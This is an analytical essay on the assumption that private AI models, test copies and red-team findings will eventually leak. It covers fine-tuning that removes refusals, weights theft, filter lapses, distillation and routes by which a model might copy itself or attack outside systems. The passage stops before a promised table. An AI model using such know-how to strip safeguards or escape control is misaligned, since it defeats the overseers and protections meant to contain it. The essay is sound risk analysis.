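# Assuming that dangerous AI models and findings will get out: how the premise works in AI safety arguments

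## What the premise says and where it comes from

The escape premise is the assumption that whatever an AI developer keeps private will eventually get out, so the full harm it could do in public counts against making it. Many arguments about the risks of artificial intelligence rely on this premise. Writers apply it to models that companies run on their own servers, models that companies have not yet released, and the dangerous abilities and attack methods that safety testers uncover. Few writers state it outright. More often it is the unspoken step between "this would be terrible in the wrong hands" and "so nobody should make it".

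In 2025, OpenAI was preparing gpt-oss, a language model that anyone would be able to download. Its researchers wanted to know the worst a determined outsider could do with it, so they trained a private copy to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the experiment. The researchers did not release the altered copy. Before the training began, a critic might have argued that because companies get hacked and employees talk, OpenAI should assess the risks of the altered copy as if it were already on the internet. On that assumption, the test would look reckless, because it would make a dangerous model public in order to measure a risk. A colleague who expected the copy to stay on the company's servers would judge the test very differently.

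The critic is invented, but published arguments come close. METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, points out that a company can end the risk from outside users by taking a model offline, and the risk from its own staff by stopping internal use. Training is different. In METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025), the claim is that "possessing the weights imposes risks absent strong security measures", even if the company never trains the model any further. That is a weaker claim than the critic's. It speaks of risk, where the critic assumes certainty, and it applies only where security is poor. (Deleting the model would also end the risk of future theft, a remedy METR does not discuss.)

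### Four kinds of artifact

In this premise, an artifact is anything an AI developer makes and keeps private. The most familiar kind is the weights of a model that the company sells access to. Customers send in questions and get answers, while the weights stay on the company's machines. Test versions, like the altered gpt-oss, are also artifacts. They come from elicitation, which means deliberately bringing out a model's strongest dangerous ability by prompting it, giving it tools or training it further.

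Unreleased models are a third kind. A company may use a new model internally for months before the public hears of it. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* argues that a foreign rival would want to steal these models most, because waiting for the public release would keep it months behind. The last kind is red-team findings, which are the working attacks, harmful answers and lists of weaknesses that testers produce when they play the attacker.

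The first three are all very large files of numbers. A red-team finding may be a page of text that an employee can memorize and take out of the company. A finding also becomes much less useful once the developer repairs the flaw it describes, but the company can't make a stolen model less useful this way.

### Weights, and why safeguards come off

The numbers in that file are the weights. RAND, an American research organisation, describes them as the learnable parameters that encode a model's core capabilities. Training adjusts them repeatedly until the model gives useful output. Training a model is expensive but running it afterwards is cheap, which makes the file worth stealing. In the interview *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Nevo, who then directed a research center at RAND, said that training OpenAI's GPT-4 cost an estimated $78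 million, while having a large language model process a thousand tokens, or word fragments, usually costs less than half a cent.

Some of a model's safeguards run on the developer's servers and are not part of the model file. The developer filters questions and answers, watches accounts for suspicious use and bans offenders. None of these safeguards apply when someone runs the model elsewhere.

Other safeguards are in the weights. Developers train a model to refuse dangerous requests, typically by fine-tuning, a further round of training that adjusts the existing weights using a comparatively small set of examples. Because the refusals are stored in the weights like any other learned behavior, anyone who has the weights can remove them with more fine-tuning. Wallace and colleagues rewarded their own model for complying with unsafe requests, and its refusals fell to nearly zero while its scores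 on general benchmarks held up. Outsiders do this too. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* reports that Hugging Face, a public library of models, hosts thousands of versions with the safeguards removed. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) therefore warns that a thief could strip a model's safeguards and redistribute the unconstrained version at scale. Removing refusals gives users access to what the model has already learned, but does not add new knowledge.

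Publishing weights is also irreversible, as the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) explains. Anyone may download the weights of an open-weight model. A hosting site can take the file down, which stops many casual users, but anyone who saved a copy still has it and can post it elsewhere. The developer also cannot push a repair to those copies, as it can for a model on its own servers.

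Theft is also irreversible, but it does not necessarily make anything public. A government that steals a model to gain an advantage has a good reason to keep it secret. The model then has one new holder, perhaps a very dangerous one, which is a different harm from everyone having it. The critic who assesses a private model "as if it were already public" overlooks this difference.

### A forecast, a design rule and a claim without a date

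People who say that a model will get out may mean any of three things, and each meaning supports a different kind of argument.

They may be forecasting that this artifact will escape within some period that matters. Such a forecast can be wrong, and it depends on what the developer does. Nevo offered a rough one. Suppose 50 employees can copy the weights, and the company is 98% sure of each of them. If their choices are independent, the chance that nobody leaks is 0.98 to the power of 50, or about 36%, so the chance that somebody does is nearly two-thirds. With five such employees, the chance of a leak is about 10%. The estimate is therefore mainly a reason to give fewer people access. Similarly, the title of the talk *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* sounds like a forecast of failure, but the speaker goes on to call the problem "quite solvable".

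Under the design rule, developers should build something so that it is safe even if it gets out. The rule makes no prediction, so it should be judged by whether its benefits outweigh its drawbacks. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) applies it to open-weight models, urging their developers to look beyond access controls and build safeguards into the model itself. The forecast that a model will get out is trivially true for open-weight models, because their developers plan to release them. For a private model, the rule is a precaution that can be wise even if the forecast is false.

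Suppose a company thinks there is a 5% chance that its model will ever be stolen. Before training, it could remove texts on dangerous pathogens from the data for $2 million, which would reduce the damage from a theft by $200 million. Five percent of $200 million is $10 million, so the company should pay for the removal, even though it believes the model will most likely never get out. These figures are invented, but with the same costs, any chance of theft above 1% would justify the removal. The company should not then count the full $200 million as a cost of training the model, because taking the precaution is not evidence that the theft will happen.

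The third version is that a dangerous model or finding will get out eventually, with no date given. It is the hardest version to refute and the least informative. Over a long enough time, escape is nearly certain whether the leak rate (the chance per year that a given artifact escapes) is 1% or 50%, but a company would plan very differently for those two rates. Lisa Thiergart (2025) makes this kind of claim in *Security*, a talk on protecting data centers, when she says that no system specification can "indefinitely" contain AI far more capable than people. She also argues for strong containment because it gives people time to find something better, which is consistent with her claim because she doesn't specify when containment would fail.

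### The rule's origins in cryptography and network security

The design rule is much older than AI. In January 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs, in *La cryptographie militaire*, set out six requirements for a cipher that an army could use in the field. The second, which became famous, is that the system must not depend on secrecy and must be able to fall into enemy hands without causing trouble. By the system he meant the tables, code books and machines. He explicitly excluded the key, which the correspondents keep secret and can change. Petitcolas (2023), in *Kerckhoffs' Principle*, draws the general lesson that every secret is a possible point of failure, so a designer should keep few of them and make them easy to replace.

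Kerckhoffs was mostly concerned with how many people would hold the secret. He wrote that one need not suspect subordinates of taking bribes to see the risk. If too many people hold the code book, any engagement that one of them fights in could compromise it. His requirements were for a method that had to serve many commanders for an unlimited time, and he accepted that plenty of ingenious schemes would do for a brief exchange of letters between a few people. By that standard, weights kept for years on a company's servers, within reach of a large staff, look a lot like the army's code book. A test model that a handful of researchers train, measure and delete within a week is closer to the exchange of letters.

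Kerckhoffs also disagreed with some authorities about timing. They held that a battlefield order needs protection for only three or four hours, so a cipher that resists for that long is good enough. His counterexample was a besieged commander who reports to the army coming to relieve him. The dispute was over how long a secret has to last, which the phrase "sooner or later" does not specify.

The mathematician Claude Shannon formalized the rule in his 1949 paper *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems*. He defined a secrecy system as a family of transformations T₁, T₂, …, Tₘ, one for each key, where key i is chosen with probability pᵢ. Enciphering the message M with key i gives the cryptogram E = TᵢM. Shannon assumed that "the enemy knows the system being used", meaning the whole family and all the probabilities. Secrecy therefore depends entirely on the enemy not knowing which key the sender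 chose.

Shannon expected readers to find this unrealistic, and he answered in part that the assumption is "pessimistic and hence safe, but in the long run realistic". That sentence contains two versions of the premise. The first half justifies a design rule, even if the enemy never learns anything. The second half is a claim with no date, which he supports by saying that one must expect any system "to be found out eventually".

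He also remarked that a system with only one key has no secrecy, because an enemy who knows the system can undo it as easily as the intended reader can. Model weights are in roughly this position. A company can encrypt the stored file with a key, but once a thief has the weights in usable form, the company has no further secret to withhold or change. So the rule fits AI models less well than the comparison with ciphers suggests.

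Security engineers now call the same idea "assume breach". *Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, is probably its fullest official statement. The older practice was to guard the edge of a network and trust whatever was inside, so an intruder who got past the edge could move about freely. Zero-trust models instead "assume that an attacker is present in the environment". The network checks the identity behind every connection, encrypts all traffic, and grants access one session at a time, with only the privileges the task requires. Equipment should act "as if" an attacker were present, so a company can follow the advice even when there is no attacker.

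These authors all explain how to build a system, and none of them argues against building one. Rose and colleagues assume that the organisation will run a network. Kerckhoffs wanted armies to use ciphers more. He complained that the need for secrecy restricted them to commanders in chief, and he asked for a method that military schools could teach openly. His rule leads to "do not build it" only if one adds that no available design would be safe once it got out.

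For some AI models that addition may well be true, given how easily safeguards can be removed. METR advises developers to "avoid developing models that their mitigations cannot safely handle", which is a rule about whether to build. But those mitigations include the security that prevents the weights from getting out. Judging whether that security is good enough requires estimating how likely an escape is, so the rule still depends on the forecast.

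### The ways out

An escape is any way an artifact or its effects leave the developer's control. The developer may release the artifact on purpose. It may leak by accident, and Thiergart said in 2025 that researchers sometimes still kept weights on their laptops. Someone may steal it. Bengio and colleagues expect attempts by attackers ranging from amateur hackers to nation-states, although they knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of weights as of December 2025. The model may also act on outside systems itself. It might copy its own weights to another computer, or break into somebody else's network while its weights stay in place, so that only the harm gets out.

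These routes need different defenses. Encryption doesn't help if a board votes to publish, and vetting staff does little if a model has an internet connection it should not have. Combining the routes into a single figure for "the chance that it gets out" obscures these differences.

A model's abilities can also be reproduced without anything escaping, when another developer reaches them by its own work. The altered gpt-oss is a good example. Wallace and colleagues modelled an adversary with technical skill and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, who starts from the public model and trains it for harm. Once gpt-oss was out, such a person could try to recreate their private test version without stealing anything. Distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers so that it gains similar abilities, is also reproduction, since the original model's weights aren't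 taken. Stolen research methods are a mixed case, because the thief takes a secret, which Thiergart notes may be only a couple of lines of code, but still has to build the model.

Distinguishing reproduction from escape matters for two reasons. First, deleting an artifact or guarding it better doesn't stop a rival from developing an equivalent independently. Second, the sooner rivals do so, the less an escape changes. Only the marginal harm, the harm an escape adds to what would have happened anyway, counts against making the artifact. If others will have an equivalent model in six months, a leak today mostly brings the danger forward by six months. The marginal harm is seldom the full harm that the escape premise counts, but it can still be great, and Bengio and colleagues warn that small additions to risk, each acceptable alone, can compound into a large one.

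## The argument step by step, with numbers

The critic in the gpt-oss example wanted OpenAI to assess its altered test copy as if it were already on the internet. Written out in full, the reasoning behind that demand has five premises:

1. The artifact would do harm H if the developer released it.
2. It will eventually escape.
3. Nobody can reverse an escape.
4. The developer's safeguards do not travel with it.
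5. Nobody else would have supplied the same thing first.

So making the artifact costs H.

Anyone who accepts all five premises must accept something close to the conclusion. But each premise needs more support than it first seems to, and the fifth is missing from most published arguments.

H counts only the harm that the artifact itself adds, so it depends on the other obstacles an attacker faces. The pseudonymous blogger 1a3orn applied this to biological weapons in *Propaganda or Science* (2023). If 99.9% of the difficulty lies in things like obtaining DNA and growing the pathogen, a model that supplies knowledge can remove only the other 0.1%. This is a little too simple, because knowledge is decisive for someone who already has a laboratory and lacks nothing else. Still, a frightening answer from a model is not enough to estimate H.

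The claim that the artifact will eventually escape has no date, and the arithmetic below supplies one.

The claim that nobody can reverse an escape is weaker for a theft than for a public release. In *The Closing Window* (2026), Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute concedes that authorities might still stop the weights from spreading if only a small group has them, although it would be extremely hard to check that nobody had made another copy.

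Barnett's paper is also the closest published argument to the whole chain. It examines how governments could keep the option of restraining AI, and concludes that they would most likely have to prevent the training of catastrophically dangerous models, because containing them afterwards is much harder. Training may take 10,000 or 100,000 specialized chips, but a cluster of a few chips can run the finished model. Ordinary training leaves copies of the weights on many machines, the developer may want to keep a copy secretly, and nobody has found a way to prove to outsiders that every copy is gone. Other states could therefore never be sure that the model had not escaped, which is a weaker claim than that it will escape. That uncertainty may be reason enough for a treaty to forbid the training. It doesn't show whether a company's own deleted test model will ever hurt anyone, since the model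 may really have been deleted even if nobody can verify it.

The premise that safeguards do not travel with the weights is largely true of current models, and not only because of attackers. *Beyond the Binary* cites research showing that well-meaning users can also weaken a model's safety training by accident when they fine-tune it for something else. A developer therefore has to measure H on a model without its refusals. The premise fails if the model never learned the dangerous capability, for example because the developer removed the relevant texts before training.

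### What would have happened anyway

The premise that nobody else would have supplied the same thing earlier comes from the debate over open-weight models. Developers publish those weights on purpose, so the argument has to be about what publication adds. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) gave the standard account in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. They call the addition "marginal risk" and define it as how much open models increase the risk of deliberate misuse beyond closed models or existing technologies such as web search. Under their framework, an analyst names the threat and the attacker, describes the risks and defenses that exist without open models, shows what risk the models add, judges how hard it would be to defend against that added risk, and states the uncertainties.

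They applied the framework to seven earlier studies of misuse and found the analysis incomplete in six. They concluded that those six studies did not by themselves show an increase in risk, not that the studies were wrong.

Kapoor and colleagues reached different verdicts in their two worked examples, which shows that the existence of an older method doesn't settle how large the marginal risk is. In February 2024, they judged the marginal risk of AI being used to find software flaws to be low, because people have long had automated tools for this and both attackers and defenders can use AI. They expected such verdicts to change as models improved. Fake sexual images of real people were also nothing new, and one bot had already produced more than 100,000 of them with older methods. But the marginal risk here was considerable, because users could fine-tune open image models to depict a specific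 person, and many of these models ran on a phone.

1a3orn's post gives an example of this comparison being left out. It checked the citations on biological risk in a policy paper about open models and found that the experimental evidence came from work with no control group, so nobody had tested how far the same people would have got with only the internet. A researcher behind one of the criticized experiments replied that a group using web search would have made the study more rigorous, and agreed that it did not show a significant increase in risk from the models of the time. But the researcher maintained that future models would increase the risk, because a model can act as a cheap expert who answers questions, which a pile of journal articles cannot. Another commenter added that even small inconveniences put people off. Both points are fair, so "the same thing" in the fifth premise has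 to cover ease of use as well as information.

According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), most evaluations still do not compare models systematically with the alternatives, and *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) calls it unclear how much risk open-weight models add over closed ones. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) offers a method for such comparisons. Analysts break an attack into steps and estimate each one without AI, using historical frequencies, past cases and expert judgment. They then repeat the estimate with AI and take the difference. The method works less well for the risk that a model might itself escape human control, because that risk has no pre-AI baseline to subtract.

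People who reject the premise need evidence too. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) examines the argument that a company adds little risk by lowering its safeguards once a rival offers a similar model with weaker ones. For misuse, the argument is correct only if attackers know about the rival's model, can switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using both models together. Williams and colleagues considered the first two conditions questionable and the third unlikely to hold.

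### The chance of an escape before others catch up

Suppose that an artifact has a constant leak rate λ. Divide a period of t years into n equal pieces. The chance of an escape in each piece is about λt/n, so the chance of getting through all of them without one is (1 − λt/n)^n. As the pieces get smaller, this approaches e^(−λt). The chance of an escape within t years is therefore

1 − e^(−λt).

When λ is small, it nearly equals the chance of an escape in one year. For example, λ = 0.1 gives a 9.5% chance. Larger values are easier to read as frequencies. With λ = 1, the average wait is one year, and the chance of an escape during the first year is 63%. All values of λ and T from here on are invented for illustration.

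With λ = 0.1, the chance of an escape is 63% over ten years and 99% over fifty, which is why "it will get out eventually" sounds plausible. But suppose outsiders will have an equivalent ability in six months without any leak. Only an escape within those six months would let them have it early, and the chance of that is 4.9%. In general, the chance q of an escape before outsiders catch up is 1 − e^(−λT), where T is the catch-up lag.

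| Leak rate λ (per year) | Catch-up lag T | Chance of escape before catch-up, q | Average time outsiders have the ability early |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 6 months | 4.9% | 4.5 days |
| 1 | 6 months | 39% | 39 days |
| 52 | 6 months | almost 100% | about 25 weeks |
| 0.1 | 10 years | 63% | 3.7 years |
| 0.1 | never | 100% | no limit |

A leak rate of 52 per year means the weights leak, on average, a week after the developer shares them with outside researchers. The critic's assumption is close to correct for such weights.

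Only the product of λ and T affects q. For q to reach 95%, λT has to be about 3, so a leak rate of 0.1 per year requires a lag of about thirty years. Two of the premises are therefore in tension, because the longer one waits for an escape to become nearly certain, the more time other people have to build the same thing.

If nobody else would ever reproduce the artifact, q tends to 1 at any leak rate above zero, and the escape premise holds. An international ban on large training runs, like the one Barnett has in mind, would bring the world closer to that case by making it harder for rivals to catch up, but the lag would still be finite. Barnett cites estimates that the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. At those rates, a training run that needs 10,000 chips today would need only one in roughly 2 to 8.5 years, so the ban would have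 to cover research as well.

The last column of the table needs a second formula. At any moment x before catch-up, the chance that the artifact has already escaped is 1 − e^(−λx). Integrating this from 0 to T gives the average time for which outsiders have the ability early:

T − (1 − e^(−λT))/λ.

With λ = 0.1 and T = 0.5, that is 0.5 − 0.4877 = 0.0123 years, or about 4.5 days. The critic who treats the model as public from the first day gets the full six months, about forty times as long. When λT is small, the result is close to λT²/2, so doubling the lag T roughly quadruples the time.

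The answer depends on who is catching up, and T should run until the people one is worried about have the ability. The AI policy researcher Miles Brundage writes in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer* that no company is more than a few months ahead of its closest competitor. But if that competitor keeps its model behind good safeguards, a terrorist group is no nearer to having it. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) rightly focuses on the would-be attacker. It uses the term "counterfactual possession" for cases where the attacker gets the knowledge even if a given researcher does not publish it, whether by discovering it independently, getting it from other attackers, or reading it when somebody else publishes.

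### What the simple model leaves out

The average of 4.5 days combines two very different outcomes. In about 95 cases out of 100 there is no early escape, and in the other five outsiders have the ability for about three months on average. The average is a fair guide where harm builds up steadily over time, as it does with fraud, but a poor one where a single use could be enough to cause the harm. The author who replied to 1a3orn made the point about a single use for transmissible viruses, which can start a pandemic from one release.

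For harm of that kind, the cautious approach is to ignore the duration and count every escape before catch-up as causing all of H. This overstates the harm if the same attacker would have built the same weapon six months later anyway. How much those six months matter depends on what defenders would have done in that time, such as repairing software or stockpiling vaccines.

Developers may also fail to notice a theft. Barnett warns that weights could get out before anyone starts watching for theft. If companies discover only one theft in five, a recorded leak rate of 0.02 means a true rate of 0.1. Defenders also won't know to hurry if a theft goes unnoticed.

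The leak rate is unlikely to stay constant, either. RAND expects protecting weights to become more important as models become more capable, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that closed models are on average more capable than open ones, which makes them more attractive to thieves. If λ changes over time, the integral of λ from 0 to T replaces λT in the formula. More importantly, the inputs rise together. A company far ahead of everyone else has a long catch-up lag, a dangerous model and many people who want to steal it. An average leak rate across all artifacts will therefore be too low for the few that matter most.

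Finally, the early holder may be the most dangerous one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that thieves would not face the reputational, legal and commercial pressures that restrain a company. AI Lab Watch, a site that follows AI companies' safety policies, raises a concern about models that greatly speed up AI research. If a rival can steal such a model immediately, the developer can't give much priority to safety without falling behind. Having the model for a few months could let the rival change the course of the race, and the formula for early possession doesn't include that effect.

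On the other hand, Shevlane and Dafoe observe that publication most helps people who can use a piece of knowledge but could not discover it themselves. A government that can steal a model from a well-guarded data center may be close to building its own, so it would gain less from the theft. Small groups would gain more but are less able to steal one. This is only partly reassuring, because a thief can sell or publish the model.

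### Weighing the benefit against qH

Let B be the benefit of making the artifact, in the same units as H. A company that wants the best result on average should make it when B is greater than qH. Under the escape premise, q is always 1, so the company should make it only when B is greater than H. The two rules lead to opposite decisions when B is between qH and H.

Suppose that a test model would do $1 billion of harm if it escaped before others caught up. Building it is worth $100 million to the company because it shows which safeguards to strengthen before a release. With λ = 0.1 and a lag of six months, the expected harm qH is about $49 million, so the company should build the model. With q fixed at 1, the expected harm is $1 billion, so the company should not. If λ is actually 1, qH is about $393 million, which still exceeds the benefit, so the company is right not to build it.

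The decision changes where q equals B/H, which here is 10%. With a lag of six months, q reaches 10% at a leak rate of about 0.21 a year. The company therefore only needs to know whether λ is above or below 0.21, not its exact value. If it is confident that λ is 0.1, it instead needs to know whether others will take more or less than about a year and three weeks to catch up.

Fixing q at 1 also makes security seem worthless. Suppose the company could spend $20 million to cut its leak rate from 1 to 0.1, which would reduce the expected harm by about $345 million. If the model will get out whatever anyone does, the same spending would not reduce the harm at all, so an assumption that sounds cautious becomes a reason not to guard the weights. It also makes deleting them seem pointless, even though a model that exists for two weeks at a leak rate of 0.1 has only about a 0.4% chance of escaping,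 provided the company erases every copy.

B is often harder to estimate than q. The post *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released* argues that open-weight models at a certain capability level reduce the danger of AI escaping human control, because they help outside safety researchers and make the public more aware of what AI can do. It also says that the argument depends on "tricky quantitative questions". Here the benefit is itself a reduction in risk, so a company that refuses to make or release something may be giving up some safety.

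Disagreements about H can be larger still. 1a3orn noted that the 2001 anthrax attacks killed five people, and argued that if open models helped to cure several cancers, the benefit might outweigh the harm from even a hundred such attacks. Critics replied that the right comparison was an engineered pandemic. With a harm that large, a small q is not very reassuring. A company could also use a rule other than comparing averages, and many people would want a stricter one for harm from which there is no recovery.

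### When small additions pile up

Suppose that twenty companies each make a test model with a 4.9% chance of getting out early. If these events are independent, the chance that at least one model gets out early is 63%. On average, the balance of benefit and harm is no worse than before, since there are also twenty benefits. But few people would knowingly accept a 63% chance of a catastrophe, and none of the twenty companies had to consider that figure.

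This is the main objection to marginal risk, and *Marginal risk is BS* argues it most forcefully. A developer can make any increase in risk look acceptable by taking smaller steps at the same pace. If ten companies each add 1% to the risk in a month, together they add 10%. The essay compares them to a laboratory with a 1% chance each month of starting a pandemic, whose staff are hardly excused by learning that another laboratory is equally careless.

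The laboratory example, though, is a case of bad marginal reasoning. One such laboratory has an 11% chance of causing a pandemic within a year and two have a 21% chance, so the second adds nearly as much risk as the first. Marginal risk shrinks only when several actors would cause the same harm. A commenter on the essay gave an example in which three developers each have an 80% chance of building an AI that could kill everyone, and whichever AI is built first has a 10% chance of being safe. The chance of disaster is 72% with one developer, 86.4% with two and 89.3% with three. Each of the three could truthfully report that it adds less than three percentage points, although together they create a risk of nearly 90%. The essayist accepted that the original calculation had been naive, but the commenter's example strengthens the essay's main complaint.

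AI companies have written this kind of reasoning into their policies. Williams and colleagues found in October 2025 that at least six of them, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, referred to competitors' models when assessing marginal risk. OpenAI said it would lower its safeguards only if this did not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and that it would announce the change publicly and stay more protective than the rival. Even with such conditions, the least careful company can lead the others to lower their safeguards. Williams and colleagues compare the situation to that of a worker who worked at five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause the disease. Each mine's owner could argue that its own precautions would have made no difference, but some courts would hold all of them liable. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) had already described a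 version of the problem in which each company behaves recklessly because it expects its competitors to.

Much of the trouble comes from a moving baseline. If each release is allowed to be 10% riskier than the last, the tenth can be about 2.6 times as risky as the model before the first, even though every release passed the test. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns of exponential growth in risk for this reason. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) adds that companies use different baselines, which makes a general rise in risk harder to detect. The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) recommends deciding on a stable level of tolerable risk before measuring any additions. Marginal risk then remains useful for assessing what a company's own artifact adds, while somebody also tracks the total.

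Shevlane and Dafoe propose a stricter remedy. Researchers would leave "someone else will publish it soon" out of the decision and ask "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" For the $1 billion test model, the company would count only the time attackers would need to develop the ability themselves, and ignore what other companies are about to release. If that stretches the lag from six months to three years, q rises from 4.9% to 26%, the expected harm rises to $259 million, and the company should no longer make the model. This seems the better calculation for a rule that every developer is supposed to follow, but it overstates what one particular leak would change if the other companies are going to publish anyway.

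## Model weights: what has leaked and how well they are guarded

The calculations so far used invented leak rates. The public history of leaks and thefts gives some idea of the real rates for model weights, and these rates depend heavily on who holds the file. Weights that Meta sent to outside researchers were on the open internet about a week later. None of the frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable models, has publicly confirmed that its weights were stolen.

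### Weights that recipients passed on

On 24 February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of four language models with 7 billion to 65 billion parameters. Meta sent the weights to researchers whose applications it approved. By 3 March somebody had posted them on the message board 4chan as a torrent, a download that users' computers share directly with one another, so there is no central copy to take down. A week later, the programmer Georgi Gerganov released software that ran the smallest model on a laptop.

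Little harm from the leak has been documented. In June 2023 the US senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wrote to Meta, warning that the leaked LLaMA model could help people commit fraud, write malware and harass others, but nobody has publicly traced a major attack to it. In July Meta published the weights of its successor, Llama 2, for almost anyone to use. If Meta would have done that anyway, the leak brought public access forward by about four and a half months, but its effect was larger if it pushed Meta towards openness.

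LLaMA leaked after one week, which corresponds to the rate of 52 leaks a year in the earlier table, but a single leak is weak evidence for a rate. At 1.3 leaks a year, a model still has a 2.5% chance of leaking in its first week, and at 190 a year, it has about the same chance of lasting longer than a week. A one-week wait is therefore compatible with any rate between those two. Also, LLaMA is famous because it leaked, and nobody has counted the models that developers shared on similar terms and that did not leak.

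The second model took longer to leak. On 28 January 2024 an anonymous user uploaded a language model called Miqu to Hugging Face. Three days later Arthur Mensch, the chief executive of the French developer Mistral, confirmed that it was an old Mistral model and blamed "an over-enthusiastic employee" of a customer with early access. Mistral had finished the main training in late September 2023, so the model leaked at most about four months later. The file carried a watermark, a hidden mark that helps a developer identify its own file and may help to trace a leak, but can't retrieve the copies. Mensch didn't demand that the uploader remove the model, and suggested crediting Mistral instead. Any lasting harm was probably commercial, because Mistral had built the model on Llama 2, which was already public, and Meta published a stronger model of the same size in April 2024.

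In both cases the developer had given the file to people it did not employ and could not supervise. The premise that weights will escape is reasonable when they are shared this way. The number of outside organisations matters less than whether their staff can copy the file. Anthropic sells its models through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and no leak of its weights from any of them has become public. Customers of those services can query the models but can't download them.

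### A break-in at a small company

NovelAI, a company that sells AI tools for writing stories and making pictures, launched its image generator on 3 October 2022. Three days later, intruders got into its code repositories. The company reported that software and source code had been stolen, but a torrent that soon circulated also included the image models.

Hobbyists blended those weights into many free anime-style image models, so NovelAI lost control of its product almost as soon as it launched it. The wider harm is less clear, because NovelAI had built its models by further training Stable Diffusion, an image model whose weights were already public. The theft therefore gave people a better version of a model they already had. Small companies with one valuable file and an ordinary code repository are poor guides to how well a frontier developer can protect a model, but the case does show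 that a thief who wants publicity can quickly make a theft irreversible.

### Access without the weights

A person can use a model without having its weights. In April 2026, Anthropic learned from an outside tip that this had happened with Claude Mythos Preview, one of its most capable models, which it was withholding from general release. A few contractors at data-labeling companies had exploited a flaw to obtain an API key, a password that lets software send requests to a model. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), the route was open for several weeks. For about two of those weeks, it gave access to Mythos Preview without the filters that block dangerous biology.

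Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it and closed the route the same day. Nobody took weights or customer data. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, thought it unlikely that the contractors had used the model for biological weapons and worried more that they had collected its answers for distillation. Anthropic could end the contractors' access to the model, which Meta could not do with LLaMA, but the contractors kept whatever they had learned or saved.

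A larger failure on the same platforms involved people who were supposed to have access. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic did not run its biology filters on any traffic from the contractors who rate its models' answers. About 50,000 people, vetted by outside vendors, generated some 133 million exchanges in that time. A setting meant for internal use had turned off both the filters and the record of what they would have caught. Anthropic later searched the transcripts with another model, which flagged 1,197 as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and all but 62 of the rest from deliberate red-teaming. Staff read those 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse.

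That result is mildly reassuring about the harm, but less so about how well developers know what has escaped. Anthropic concluded that there was "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us", and conceded that before April 2026 a malicious person could probably have got a job at one of its vendors.

A model can also be reproduced or escape while its weights stay in place. Rivals can train on its answers, as US agencies accused six China-based companies of doing, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). A model can also attack outside systems, as OpenAI's models did to Hugging Face in July 2026 (Hiscott and Hendrycks, *AISN #78*, 2026).

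### Source code and trade secrets

On 31 March 2026 Anthropic accidentally published the source code of Claude Code, its programming assistant. An update included a debugging file that let anyone reconstruct about half a million lines of code. Users noticed within hours, and copies spread at once. Competitors could study how the product worked and which features were coming. The leak contained no weights, because Claude Code is a separate program that sends a user's requests to the model and carries out the model's instructions.

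Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, began uploading confidential files to a personal account in May 2022 and continued for about a year. The files described the chips and software that Google uses to train AI in its data centers. He copied text into a note-taking program on his work laptop and turned the notes into PDFs, which helped him avoid immediate detection. Around the end of 2023, Google worked out what he had taken. In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted him on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. The convictions did not depend on anyone having built a working system from the files.

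Early in 2023, a hacker also got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and took details of how the company's technology worked, though not from the systems that held its models. OpenAI told its employees that April, and the public found out in July 2024.

### No confirmed theft

Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed theft of weights as of December 2025, although they noted other breaches and uneven security across the industry. Most of these cases are consistent with that statement. The people who leaked LLaMA and Miqu passed on a file that the developer had supplied, rather than stealing it from the developer's own systems, and Ding and OpenAI's intruder took secrets other than weights. NovelAI is the hardest case to reconcile, since intruders did take a model. The most likely explanation is that Bengio and colleagues were thinking of general-purpose models, the subject of their report,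 and that NovelAI's notice did not mention weights.

No confirmed theft of a frontier model's weights had become public by early December 2026, but there had been break-ins. In one, three researchers at Hacktron, a small Indian security firm, got into OpenAI with the help of an Anthropic model (CBS News, *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model*, 2026). The researchers were looking for weaknesses, and getting into a company is not the same as copying its weights, but the case shows that a small team with a good model can get past a frontier developer's defenses.

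It is possible to estimate a limit on the theft rate even when nobody has observed a theft. Suppose that each developer has the same constant rate λ of losing some of its weights to a thief. The chance of seeing no theft in n lab-years, meaning n years of operation summed over all the developers, is e^(−λn). To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set this chance to 5%:

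e^(−λn) = 0.05, so λ = −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. Five leading developers from 2023 to 2025 make 15 lab-years, so the upper bound is 3/15, or 20% a year per lab. (Strictly, a rate of 0.2 means an 18% chance of at least one theft in a year.) If only half of all thefts become known, the chance of no known thefts is e^(−λn/2), and the bound doubles to 40% a year.

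The bound is the highest theft rate that is plausible given the record, and the real rate could be far lower. The table shows the chance of hearing about no thefts in 15 lab-years at several possible rates.

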